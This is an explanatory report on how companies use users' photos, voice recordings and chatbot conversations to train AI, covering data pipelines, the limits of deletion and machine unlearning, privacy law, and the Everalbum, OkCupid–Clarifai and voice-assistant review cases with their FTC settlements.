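# Private user data in AI training: the known cases and what followed

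## How user inputs become training data, and what users are told

Companies that run consumer services hold large amounts of their users' photos, voice recordings, private messages and, since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, chatbot conversations. Many of these companies also develop artificial intelligence (AI), for which this material is useful. Since 2014, when a dating site handed over its members' photos for face recognition, companies have repeatedly used such material in ways that the people who supplied it did not expect. The most recent cases are lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in late 2026.

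A user input is anything a person gives a service, such as a typed message, file, photo, voice recording or video. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, on example data. It includes fine-tuning, a later round of adjustment on a smaller data set. User inputs appeal to developers partly because other text is running short. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers admit they have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can, which gives them a reason to use their own customers' inputs.

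### From a message to a model

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write an email telling her employer she has epilepsy, and ends the request with her name and phone number.

The company's servers store the text of the request, along with the account it came from and details of the device. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers its chatbot, lists prompts, uploaded files, recordings, shared screens, IP addresses, general location and information from connected apps among the data the company collects. Gemini can also switch on by accident when a noise resembles "Hey Google", and if it responds, Google treats the recording like any other request.

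How long the log lasts depends on the company and the user's settings. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to remove deleted conversations with its chatbot Claude from storage within 30 days. If the user allows training, however, Anthropic may keep conversations in its training pipelines for up to five years, in a form that no longer names the account.

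The company then selects the inputs it will use, largely by account type and user settings. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI excludes business accounts by default, along with "temporary" chats and new conversations of people who have opted out. Users could easily miss the exceptions. If someone who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Whatever the user has chosen, Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its safety systems to train the models that help it enforce its rules.

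Before anyone reads or trains on the text, the company may remove identifiers in either of two ways. One is to cut the link to the account. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes automatically separating chats from the user's ID. This doesn't remove names inside the message, so the woman's signature would remain. The other way is to search the text itself. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that does this, and the company uses a version of it internally. It replaces names, phone numbers, addresses, account numbers and a few other kinds of detail with labels such as "private person". None of its eight categories covers illness, so the epilepsy would stay in the text, as would anything else in the email that a colleague might recognise. The result is pseudonymised data, which no longer contains direct identifiers but which someone may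 still be able to trace to a person.

Filters also miss some identifiers, and in a popular service even a small error rate leaves many behind. Suppose a company collects one million messages, each containing one identifier, and its filter masks 95% of the identifiers. The other 50,000 stay in the text used for training, and if reviewers read a random 1% of the messages, they see about 500 of the missed identifiers. OpenAI found that Privacy Filter caught about 98% of the personal details in a standard test set. At that rate, it would miss nearly 20,000 of the million identifiers. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and that its accuracy may vary across languages and naming conventions.

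Employees or contractors then read, listen to or score some of the messages, usually to produce training or test data. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. OpenAI sends portions of user content to outside providers, where people label it. Both companies tell users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The warning is reasonable because removing account details cannot guarantee anonymity. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta, the owner of Facebook, and identified at least one person from the chats the workers shared.

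Training turns the selected text into changes in the weights. OpenAI, in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. After each small batch of examples, the training program works out how the error would change if each weight went up slightly, a list of numbers called the gradient, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

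new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The guesses improve over millions of such steps. If the woman's email is in the data, it contributes to one or more of these gradients.

Finally, the company releases the model, usually by running it on its own servers behind an app. Some companies, including Meta, have also published model weights for anyone to download, and they cannot take back the downloaded copies.

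### What deletion leaves behind

If the woman deletes her chat a month later, the company can erase the stored message, but this does not change the model's weights. Anthropic says that a deleted chat will not be used in future training but remains part of training runs already in progress and models already trained.

Nobody can subtract the effect of her message from the finished model. Each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, which every earlier batch has already changed, so her message affected its own training step and, slightly, every step after it. No entry in the model corresponds to her email. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an engineer can find a record and delete it. The dependable way to get a model free of her message is to remove it from the training data and train a new model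 from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

Researchers have looked for cheaper methods under the name "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026) set out the strict standard in *Position*: an exact method must produce a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the part to be removed. They judge that large models can rarely meet this standard, and most research aims at an approximation. Many methods called unlearning do something weaker, such as training the model to refuse certain questions or making a particular answer less likely. The underlying information often survives, and can be brought out by rephrasing the question, fine-tuning the model a little further, or even compressing its weights to save memory.

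Copies of user data can also persist outside a model's weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists search indexes, caches and the long-term memories that chatbots build up about their users, and concludes that deleting a source record does not by itself show that its influence is gone.

A single message among many millions usually changes a model's weights very little, and the finished model may show no detectable sign of it. As OpenAI and Anthropic both stress, models do not store text the way a database does, but they do memorise some of their training examples closely enough to repeat them. Tests on released models have extracted such passages. *Consumer protection in the age of AI*, which Robinson, Graeden and colleagues wrote while at the firm Luminos.law, calls deleting the entire model the only reliable way to remove training data, and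 US authorities have ordered companies to delete models.

Pseudonymisation helps hide a user's identity from reviewers, but once a company has cut the link between a chat and an account, it may no longer be able to find the chat when the user asks for its removal. OpenAI promises to delete cleared chats within 30 days, except those it has already stripped of identifiers and detached from the account. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, because they are no longer attached to the account.

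### What users are told, and how practice departs from it

Most of these details appear somewhere in the companies' documents, but rarely in one place. King and colleagues read 28 documents from six US chatbot developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that almost every company described some of its practices only in pages outside its main privacy policy. For OpenAI alone they needed six documents. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. This conclusion is tentative, since Amazon's written policies did not mention the subject and the researchers relied on a short notice in its chatbot's interface. Companies often reserve the right to use inputs by writing that they "may" do so, without saying how often they do.

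Whether a company uses people's inputs often depends on the default setting. Under an opt-in, the company uses inputs only if the user agrees, while under an opt-out it uses them unless the user finds a setting and turns it off. Google applies both rules to conversations in Gemini Live, its voice feature. It uses the audio to improve its services only if the user switches that on, but it uses the transcript as long as the general setting for saving activity is on. OpenAI, in *What if I want to keep my history on*, tells people with personal ChatGPT accounts that data sharing is "enabled for you by default". For its business customers, sharing is off by default. King and colleagues found the same split across the industry: organisations that pay for business accounts get privacy automatically, while ordinary users have to ask for it, if they can get it at all.

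Opting out at OpenAI applies only to new conversations. At Anthropic, it also applies to earlier chats, but only for future training.

Practice can depart from what users expect in five ways, and a single case often involves more than one.

In the simplest case, a company says it will not use inputs for training, or will do so only with permission, and then breaks that promise. In a January 2024 post, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned AI companies that they must keep such promises wherever they make them, including in marketing material. It added that leaving out an important fact can be as serious as stating a false one.

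Vague clauses can mislead users without being false. If a policy allows the company to use inputs to "improve our services", a reader may think this means fixing bugs when the company is training a model. Google's Gemini notice still contains the phrase, but it also states that the listed purposes extend to generative AI models. Many older policies had no such statement.

Companies sometimes change their terms to allow AI training after people have uploaded photos or written messages, and the new terms sometimes cover that older material too. The FTC warned in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and to inform them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

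A company whose training setting is on by default may have disclosed everything accurately. The complaint is that most people never learned they could turn it off. King and colleagues note that consumers rarely read privacy policies and argue that developers who rely on defaults never obtain real consent.

Lastly, a company may fail to honour a deletion or opt-out request by keeping recordings that a user has deleted, or by continuing to train on a user's data after the user has refused. This differs from limits on such requests that companies disclose in advance, such as Google's policy of keeping reviewed chats for three years even if the user deletes them.

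### The rules that authorities apply

None of these five departures is automatically illegal. The broadest US rule is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's overview of its powers, revised in July 2025, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Section 5 contains no general duty to ask before training on someone's data, so the FTC's cases tend to depend on what the company had told people.

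The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 is stricter. Services aimed at children under 13, and services that know a particular user is under 13, must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information, including voice recordings. Parents can have the information deleted, and the company may keep it only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected.

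In the European Union, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, bars companies from processing personal data unless they have one of six legal bases. Two of them matter most for training. Consent must be given freely and actively. Legitimate interests allows a company to use data without asking if it needs the data for a genuine purpose that the person's rights do not outweigh, but the person has a right to object. The choice of legal basis often shows in a product's settings. Google relies on legitimate interests when it uses Gemini chats to improve its models, but on consent when it uses audio recordings, so users have to switch the latter on. The GDPR also requires companies to explain in clear language what data they collect, for which purposes, on which legal basis and for how long, and to tell people before using the data for a new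 purpose. Bogen and colleagues note that it is still debated whether the GDPR's right to erasure extends to trained models.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 2011, relies heavily on consent tied to a stated purpose. A company that collects data for one service generally needs new consent to use it for an unrelated purpose, and needs a guardian's consent for children under 14. Since 2020 the Act has allowed companies to process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest.

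### Four kinds of evidence

What the public knows about these cases comes from sources of very uneven strength, and four labels keep them apart.

- *Found by an authority* means that a court or regulator examined the point and decided it. Such findings can fall later: Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, and a court challenge overturned the decision.
- *Admitted by the company* covers what a company has acknowledged in a policy, a public statement or a court filing. An admission that something happened need not be an admission that it was wrong.
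- *Alleged* applies to claims that no authority has decided and the company has not conceded, whether they come from a lawsuit, a former worker or a news report.
- *Denied or corrected* applies where the company disputes a claim, or where later evidence has shown an alarm to be mistaken. A denial alone leaves the question open, while a correction can settle it.

When a company settles with the FTC, the conduct described in the agency's complaint remains alleged unless the company has acknowledged it elsewhere. The FTC can issue a complaint once it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and the company can accept a consent order, a settlement that binds it for years, without admitting liability. Violating the order can bring civil penalties.

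## Photos used for face recognition: Ever and OkCupid, 2014 to 2026

The FTC has settled two cases in which companies used people's photos to train face recognition software. Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app called Ever, trained its own software on its customers' photos and settled in 2021. The dating site OkCupid gave its members' photos to another company, Clarifai, in 2014, three years before Everalbum built its first data set, but did not settle until 2026. Both settled without admitting or denying the charges, although the companies involved have confirmed some of the facts.

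### Ever: a photo app with a second business

Ever was an app that let people upload photos and videos from their phones to the company's servers and collect pictures they had posted on Facebook or Instagram. The app dates from 2013 according to NBC News and from 2015 according to the FTC. About 12 million people installed it. It was free, with a few paid extras, and the chief executive, Doug Aley, told NBC that he and his colleagues had realised this "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business". Around the end of 2016 they began to explore face recognition. After announcing the new focus, the company raised $16 million at the end of 2017, more than half of its total investment by 2019.

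In May 2019, Solon and Farivar reported for NBC News, in *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business*, that the company was offering face recognition to businesses, police forces and the military under the brand name Ever AI. It advertised a private collection of 13 billion photos and videos, which Aley confirmed came from users of the app. At that point only private companies had signed contracts, among them the robot maker SoftBank Robotics. Aley also said that Ever AI did not give its customers the photos or any information identifying users, and the FTC later agreed.

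Before April 2019, Ever's privacy policy presented face recognition as a way to help users organise their files and share them with the right people. It also said that files "may be used to help improve and train our products and these technologies". A reader would probably have taken "our products" to mean the photo app. On 15 April, a week after NBC first contacted the company, Everalbum added that some of the technologies "may be used in our separate products and services for enterprise customers", including face recognition, but that users' files and personal information would not be. Aley said the change was prompted by other recent press stories, not by NBC's questions, and that the old policy had covered the company and its customers well. Most of the seven users NBC interviewed had not known about the training.

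### How users' faces became training data

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a face embedding. If the lists from two pictures are similar enough, the software treats the pictures as showing the same person. To train it, engineers need many pictures sorted by person. The training program adjusts the software's weights so that pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce different ones. The software learns most from pictures of the same face in different light, from different angles and years apart.

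A family photo collection contains many such pictures, and Ever's users also labelled them. In February 2017 Everalbum introduced a feature called "Friends", which grouped photos by the faces in them and let users add tags such as "Jane" or "Mom". Other users could not see the tags, but a tagged group is a set of labelled examples of one face that can be used for training.

Everalbum at first ran the feature on publicly available software, but soon began developing its own. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company describes four data sets, built between September 2017 and August 2019, that combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public data sets. Everalbum's scripts selected faces that were sharp and large enough, removed duplicates, and kept only tagged people who appeared in a minimum number of pictures. They skipped deactivated accounts and, for three of the four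 data sets, faces that the company's software classified as under 13.

| Data set | Users whose photos Everalbum left out, beyond the general filters | What Everalbum did with the resulting software |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | None | Tested and discarded it |
| April 2018 | Those it believed lived in the United States or the EU | Tested and discarded it |
| June 2018 | Those it believed lived in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the EU | Submitted it to a US government institute for accuracy tests |
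| August 2019 | Those who had not switched face recognition on | Used it in the app and in the products it sold to businesses |

The one version that the FTC tied to a commercial product therefore came from users who had agreed to face recognition. But the pop-up message asking for their agreement described only automatic albums "of you and your friends" and did not mention that the company would sell software trained on the pictures. The friends and relatives in the photos could not answer the message, but Everalbum's help page told users that by turning the feature on they were confirming that everyone in their pictures approved.

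It is less clear what Ever AI sold before August 2019. The company was already advertising software trained on users' photos when NBC published its report, and the FTC did not say whether customers received the June 2018 version.

### The charges against Everalbum

The FTC announced its complaint and a proposed settlement in January 2021. Both counts concern false statements, and the FTC did not charge the training itself as a violation.

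The first count is about the default setting. When Everalbum launched "Friends", it switched face recognition on for every user of the mobile app, with no way to switch it off. From May 2018 it kept the feature off for users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the EU unless they clicked "Yes" on the pop-up. Everyone else got the same choice only in April 2019. In July 2018, the company published a help article telling users that when face recognition was on, "you are letting us know that it's ok" to use the face data. According to the FTC, this implied that the feature stayed off until the user enabled it, which was false for users everywhere else. The lack of an earlier choice for those users is also hard to reconcile with Aley's assurance to NBC that users had always been able to keep their photos out of training.

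About 75,000 of the roughly 300,000 people who answered the pop-up turned face recognition off. Rohit Chopra, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) that Texas, Illinois and Washington all had laws on face recognition or biometric data (data about a person's physical traits). He concluded that the company had taken care where a state law applied and deceived Americans elsewhere.

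The second count concerns photos that Everalbum kept after users deactivated their accounts. About 36,000 people had done so since January 2017. In several replies to customers, the company had written that deactivating an account would "permanently delete all photos and videos", and its privacy policy promised to try to delete information as soon as possible on request. The FTC alleged that until October 2019 Everalbum deleted none of these photos and stored them indefinitely. It then began deleting the contents of accounts that had been deactivated for more than three months. This count is about retention because the training scripts skipped deactivated accounts.

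The app had closed before the settlement. The company, which had renamed its face recognition business Paravision, announced the closure in July 2020 and shut the app down that September, blaming competition from large technology firms. In *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service*, the company acknowledged that training models on users' photos, for business customers as well as for the app, had caused confusion. It promised to delete all the photos and videos and never to train on them again, but made no promise about the models it had already trained.

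### The terms of the 2021 order

The settlement became final in May 2021, without changes, after a period for public comment. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* sets out these terms:

- Everalbum must not misrepresent how it collects, uses, shares, keeps or deletes personal information, how much control people have over this, or how well it protects the information.
- Before it uses a consumer's biometric data to create a face embedding or to train a face recognition model, it must obtain the person's express consent. It must first explain every purpose in a notice separate from the privacy policy. Products offered only outside the United States are exempt.
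- Within 30 days it had to delete the photos and videos of everyone who had asked to deactivate an account.
- Within 90 days it had to delete the face embeddings of all users who had not expressly consented to them.
- Within the same 90 days it had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the biometric data of Ever's users.
- For ten years it must give a copy of the order to its directors, senior officers and responsible managers, and collect signed receipts.
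- It had to file a sworn compliance report after one year, and must notify the FTC within 14 days of a bankruptcy filing or a relevant change in its structure.
- For ten years it must create records of its accounts, staff, customer complaints and public privacy statements, and keep each for five years. The FTC can demand documents and interview employees who agree to it.
- The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the FTC goes to court over a violation.

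The clause on models is broader than the clause on face embeddings. Everalbum could keep the embeddings of users who had consented, but it had to destroy every model trained on their faces, including the August 2019 version. Because the clause included models trained only "in part" on users' faces, Everalbum could not keep a model by arguing that most of the training pictures came from public data sets.

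Chopra welcomed the order because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted it with two 2019 settlements in which a majority of commissioners had let Google and YouTube keep algorithms improved with children's data and let Facebook keep its face recognition technology.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014 Clarifai, a young company developing image recognition, needed pictures. Its founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to OkCupid co-founder Maxwell Krohn that the dating site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) quotes the email from court documents. Match Group, which also owns Tinder, had bought OkCupid in 2011.

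According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, filed in March 2026, OkCupid gave Clarifai access in September 2014 to nearly three million photos, along with the users' demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were directly involved. Clarifai paid nothing and provided no service in return, and the two companies signed no agreement on what Clarifai could do with the data. The FTC says OkCupid shared the data because all of its founders had personally invested in Clarifai.

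OkCupid's privacy policy was much more specific than Ever's. It said the site did not share personal information "except as indicated in this Privacy Policy" or after informing members and letting them opt out. The policy listed the permitted recipients: service providers, business partners, companies in the same group, and authorities with a legal claim to the data. Clarifai was none of these, in the FTC's view, and OkCupid never told its members about the transfer. The FTC charged OkCupid with deceptive sharing, so it did not need to show that anyone had trained a model on the photos.

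The public learned of the transfer almost five years later. *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* (Metz, 2019), published in the *New York Times*, reported that companies and researchers were compiling dozens of face databases without the knowledge of the people in them, and named OkCupid among the sources. The FTC alleges that executives at OkCupid and Match knew the article was coming and prepared a statement that obscured what had happened. OkCupid told members who asked that "any implication that OkCupid released users' information" to Clarifai was false.

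The article led to an FTC investigation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group, Inc* (2023) that the agency issued a formal demand for information in March 2020 and argued with Match over it for more than two years. In May 2022 the FTC asked the court to make the company produce 136 documents. According to HaystackID, a legal technology firm, Match had withheld nearly all the relevant internal messages, claiming they were confidential communications with lawyers. The FTC eventually won access to the documents.

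Users of both services sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets individuals claim damages. An Illinois member of OkCupid sued Clarifai, but in 2021 a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the company had broken the law. The judge held that the court had no jurisdiction over Clarifai, which had only two customers in Illinois and had made seven cents from sales to them, according to the National Law Review. In October 2020, a user of Ever filed a proposed class action in California, where Ever was based, seeking up to $5,000 per violation, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges biometric privacy violations from face recognition algorithm training*.

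### The OkCupid settlement and Clarifai's deletion

On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid's operating company, Humor Rainbow, and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars both companies from misrepresenting how or why they handle personal information, or what their privacy controls do. They must file a compliance report after a year and create records for ten years. The order lasts 20 years and covers only OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, so it does not apply to Tinder or Match's other brands.

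The companies pay nothing, and they do not have to notify the members whose photos they shared or set up a privacy programme. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out that many earlier FTC privacy orders did impose such duties. The order also contains no deletion clause, and it could hardly have bound Clarifai, which was not a party to the case. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. OkCupid had broken its own promise by giving Clarifai the data it asked for.

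OkCupid's spokesperson said that the company had settled without admitting wrongdoing, that the alleged conduct "does not reflect how OkCupid operates today", and that it had strengthened its privacy practices since 2014.

Critics objected mainly to the missing deletion clause. Douglas Farrar, a former FTC director of public affairs, said in The New Republic's *Trump’s FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* (2026) that "Clarifai still has those images" and had already trained models on them. On 7 April, eight days after the announcement, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, according to a document that Reuters saw. On 16 April it told the office of Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared the data with third parties. Trahan welcomed the news but argued that the FTC should have insisted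 on this from the start. An FTC spokesperson dismissed the issue as "manufactured by Democrats".

Clarifai gave its assurance about its models to a politician's office, and no published order required it to. When Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long it had used them, Clarifai did not reply.

### How a model deletion order works

In a model deletion order, a regulator requires a company to destroy wrongly used data and any models built from it. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, its software would have recognised faces just as well as before, so the company would have lost little.

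The order against Everalbum shows the usual steps for deleting models. The FTC defines the affected models by the data that went into them. The company must work out from its own records which models fit the definition, delete them by a deadline, and send the FTC a sworn statement confirming the deletion. A false statement would be perjury, and in 2021 each violation of a final order could cost up to $43,280. The only exception is material the company must keep for legal reasons, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit. It must describe this material in its statement and delete it once the obligation ends.

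The FTC had already made a similar demand for the deletion of technology along with data in 2019, over Facebook data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited, although Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a free-market legal group, thought this was the first FTC settlement to do so. The FTC made the demand again in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data from its diet app Kurbo. In 2023 it obtained comparable orders against the school platform Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and Amazon's camera business Ring, while its order on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa restricted the use of recordings that customers had asked to delete.

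The first weakness is that companies certify their own deletions. The Everalbum order provides for no outside auditor. The FTC can ask for records and interviews, but a model's weights do not show whose photos trained it, so any check depends on the company's records of which models it trained, when, and on what data. The public sees even less. After the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked for more openness, the FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report. Aley signed it under penalty of perjury in May 2022, after the whole company had taken the name Paravision. In the report's only sentence on deletion, Paravision states that it submitted the required confirmations on time. The report does not list the models or describe how the company identified them.

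According to the same report, Paravision says it trained the software it now sells only on public data sets, images from employees who had consented in writing, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and Europe, whose contracts require them to obtain consent. It says it used no data from Ever's users. The company could therefore keep selling face recognition, and it continued to advertise high rankings in US government accuracy tests. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports the company as saying that it had deleted the data and algorithms before the order became final. If so, the order mostly confirmed a change that Paravision had already made, possibly because it knew what the FTC would demand.

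The order also does not cover copies of the software that customers might hold. Everalbum had to destroy its own models, but if a business had installed the software on its own computers, nothing in the order required Everalbum to recall it or the customer to stop using it. The order is unclear, too, about new models trained with the help of old ones. Suppose engineers use an old model to sort a million new photos by person, and then train a replacement on the sorted photos. The replacement has never processed a picture from Ever, but its training labels came from a model that had. The order's definition does not settle whether the replacement was developed "in part" with users' biometric data.

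Deletion also comes late. Everalbum compiled its first data set in September 2017, and the order became final in May 2021, three years and eight months later. The order allowed 90 days for deletion, so the models could lawfully have existed for almost four years. In the OkCupid case, Clarifai's deletion in April 2026 came 11 years and seven months after the transfer in September 2014, and six years and nine months after the press report of July 2019. Face recognition changed a great deal over that time, and a company would probably have replaced a model from 2014 long before anyone asked it to delete one. A deletion order cannot take back what the company earned or learned from the old model.

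### Why neither company paid a fine

The FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, as it explained in its reply to the World Privacy Forum, which had criticised the absence of a penalty (FTC, 2021). Everalbum had no earlier order against it, so the FTC could only place it under a new order and penalise it if it broke that order. The agency added that it had been urging Congress to allow penalties for first offences. A first violation of COPPA, the children's privacy law, can already lead to a penalty, and Google and YouTube paid one in their 2019 settlement.

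Chopra thought that the FTC shared the blame. Under section 18 of the Act, it can turn settled principles into formal rules, and companies can face penalties the first time they break one. The commissioners had approved scores of settlements over deceptive privacy practices but had never written such a rule.

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a federal court for an order against a company, and for decades the agency also used it to make companies repay what they had gained. In April 2021, two weeks before the Everalbum order became final, the Supreme Court ruled that the section does not authorise such payments. Match benefited from that ruling in an unrelated case in 2022. Venable's *FTC v. Match Group, Inc* describes how a Texas federal court held that the FTC could not seek money from the company under section 13(b). When the FTC sued over OkCupid in 2026, it relied on the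 section again and asked only for an injunction and other unspecified relief.

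## Voice assistants and home cameras, 2019 to 2026

Voice assistants and home cameras record people inside their homes, sometimes when nobody has asked them to, whereas people in the Ever and OkCupid cases had uploaded the photos themselves. In 2019 the public learned that workers were listening to recordings from Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri to improve the software, and all three companies confirmed it. In 2023 the US government brought cases over Alexa and over Ring, Amazon's home camera business. Amazon settled both without admitting the charges.

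### What the listeners did

A smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo keeps its microphone on and waits for a wake phrase such as "Alexa". When it detects the phrase, it sends the sound that follows to the company's servers. Speech recognition software there turns the sound into text, and other software works out what the user wants.

To train speech recognition, engineers need recordings paired with correct transcripts. The software can draft a transcript, but a person has to listen and fix the mistakes. In *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I* (Newcomb, 2019), Richard Ford, chief scientist at the security firm Forcepoint, said that the best recordings come from real use, with barking dogs and people who change their minds. He said companies could pay volunteers instead, but truly realistic data would probably still have to come from everyday life.

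On 10 April 2019 Bloomberg's Matt Day, Giles Turner and Natalia Drozdiak reported that thousands of people were transcribing and annotating Alexa recordings, which Amazon fed back into the software. The team included Amazon employees and contractors in Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, according to Privacy International's summary, *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* Amazon confirmed that it annotated "an extremely small sample" to train its speech recognition and language understanding systems, and said that the workers had no direct access to information identifying the customer. Customers could opt out through two settings in the Alexa app.

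In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported on Google Assistant after listening to more than a thousand recordings. VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* describes the review system, which a worker at a Google subcontractor showed its reporters. Reviewers checked automatic transcripts, noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and wrote down every cough. About a dozen people did this for Dutch, and thousands did it worldwide. Google told users in its terms that it stored their recordings, but not that people might listen to them. Its Dutch branch told viewers in a video that "you are not being eavesdropped". Google replied in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that its language experts reviewed around 0.2% of audio clips, and called the work a critical part of building speech technology.

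On 26 July the Guardian published a Siri contractor's account. MIT Technology Review reported that contractors transcribed a sample of recordings and graded them on whether the user had meant to activate Siri, whether Siri could help and whether its response was appropriate. Apple told the Guardian that it used fewer than 1% of Siri recordings this way, and a month later put the share at less than 0.2%. Its terms did not explicitly mention that people listened to recordings. Amazon and Google customers could opt out of some uses of their recordings, but people who did not want Apple to use theirs had to stop using Siri.

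Facebook had people evaluate audio from its Messenger app to improve the app's transcription feature. Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced an investigation in August 2019 (White and Drozdiak, 2019, *Germany Is Investigating Facebook for Transcribing Users’ Audio Messages*). The investigation covered speech between people as well as commands to machines.

### Recordings that nobody meant to make

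Google's wake-phrase software sometimes starts a recording when a background noise or a few words resemble "Ok Google", an error the company calls a "false accept". In 153 of the clips that VRT heard, nobody had given the command. That is about 15% if VRT heard close to a thousand clips, but the share among all of Google's clips may differ because these came from a leak. The 153 clips included bedroom conversations, quarrels, parents talking with their children and business calls.

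One of Bloomberg's sources said Alexa reviewers each transcribed as many as 100 accidental recordings a day. The Guardian's source said Siri contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. The sound of a zipper could activate Siri, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

Reviewers heard accidental recordings partly because identifying them was one of their tasks. To stop Siri from responding to zippers, engineers need to know which sounds have triggered it by mistake, so someone has to separate these recordings from genuine requests. A company can reduce accidental recordings by making the software less sensitive, but the device will then miss more genuine requests.

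All three companies said they detached recordings from customers' accounts before review, but people could still be identified if someone said an address aloud. VRT's reporters traced several speakers and played them their recordings, and one couple recognised the voices of their son and grandchild. Reviewers also looked up unfamiliar names on Google or Facebook to spell them correctly, which often revealed who was speaking. Some Siri recordings came with contacts, location and app data, according to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019).

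Google said it told reviewers not to transcribe background conversations, but one of VRT's sources said he had to describe a clip of a woman in distress, and workers had no clear guidelines for such cases. Two Amazon workers said they had heard what they believed was a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania who had asked for guidance said they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

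### What Google and Apple changed

Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, opened a procedure to stop Google's human review of audio recordings for three months from 1 August 2019, the longest the GDPR allows for such an order. The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reported that Google suspended the reviews across the EU before he could issue the order. Caspar's office pointed out that the devices also recorded household members and guests, and invited Apple and Amazon to review their own practices. Apple suspended its grading programme worldwide on 2 August.

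Apple apologised on 28 August and set out new rules in *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019). It would no longer keep audio by default. Users could opt in to sharing their recordings, and only Apple employees, not contractors, would listen to them. It would also try to delete any recording Siri made by accident.

In the same statement, Apple acknowledged that it sometimes trained Siri on both the audio and the automatic transcripts of requests. It stopped using the audio by default but said it would continue to use the transcripts. According to an Apple support document described in iClarified's *Apple Posts New Support Document on Siri Privacy and Grading* (2019), the company kept transcripts for up to six months and used them in training even if the user had not opted in.

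Google announced its changes on 23 September (Segarra, 2019, *Google Says It’s Cutting Back on Audio Data Collection*). In *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*, Google apologised for not making it easy to understand how it used people's data, and said it had paused human transcription globally. When transcription resumed, it would include only users who confirmed their audio setting, and Google would state there that people might listen. Google also promised to delete most stored audio after a few months and to let users make their devices less sensitive to the wake phrase.

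As with Siri, the use of text continued after the restrictions on audio. In 2026 Google still told users that human reviewers, including people at outside companies, read and annotated their Assistant queries after Google disconnected the text from their accounts.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Users sued Apple and Google in the summer of 2019, soon after the press reports. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle *Lopez v. Apple* at the end of 2024, and Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* in January 2026. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

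The users alleged that the assistants had recorded private conversations without hearing a wake phrase, and that the companies had shared the recordings with third parties. Some also believed they had seen advertisements for things they had only mentioned aloud. Training played a minor part in both cases. The users objected to the companies' use of accidental recordings, including to improve the software, but their claims concerned recording and disclosure. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the companies could lawfully train on accidental recordings.

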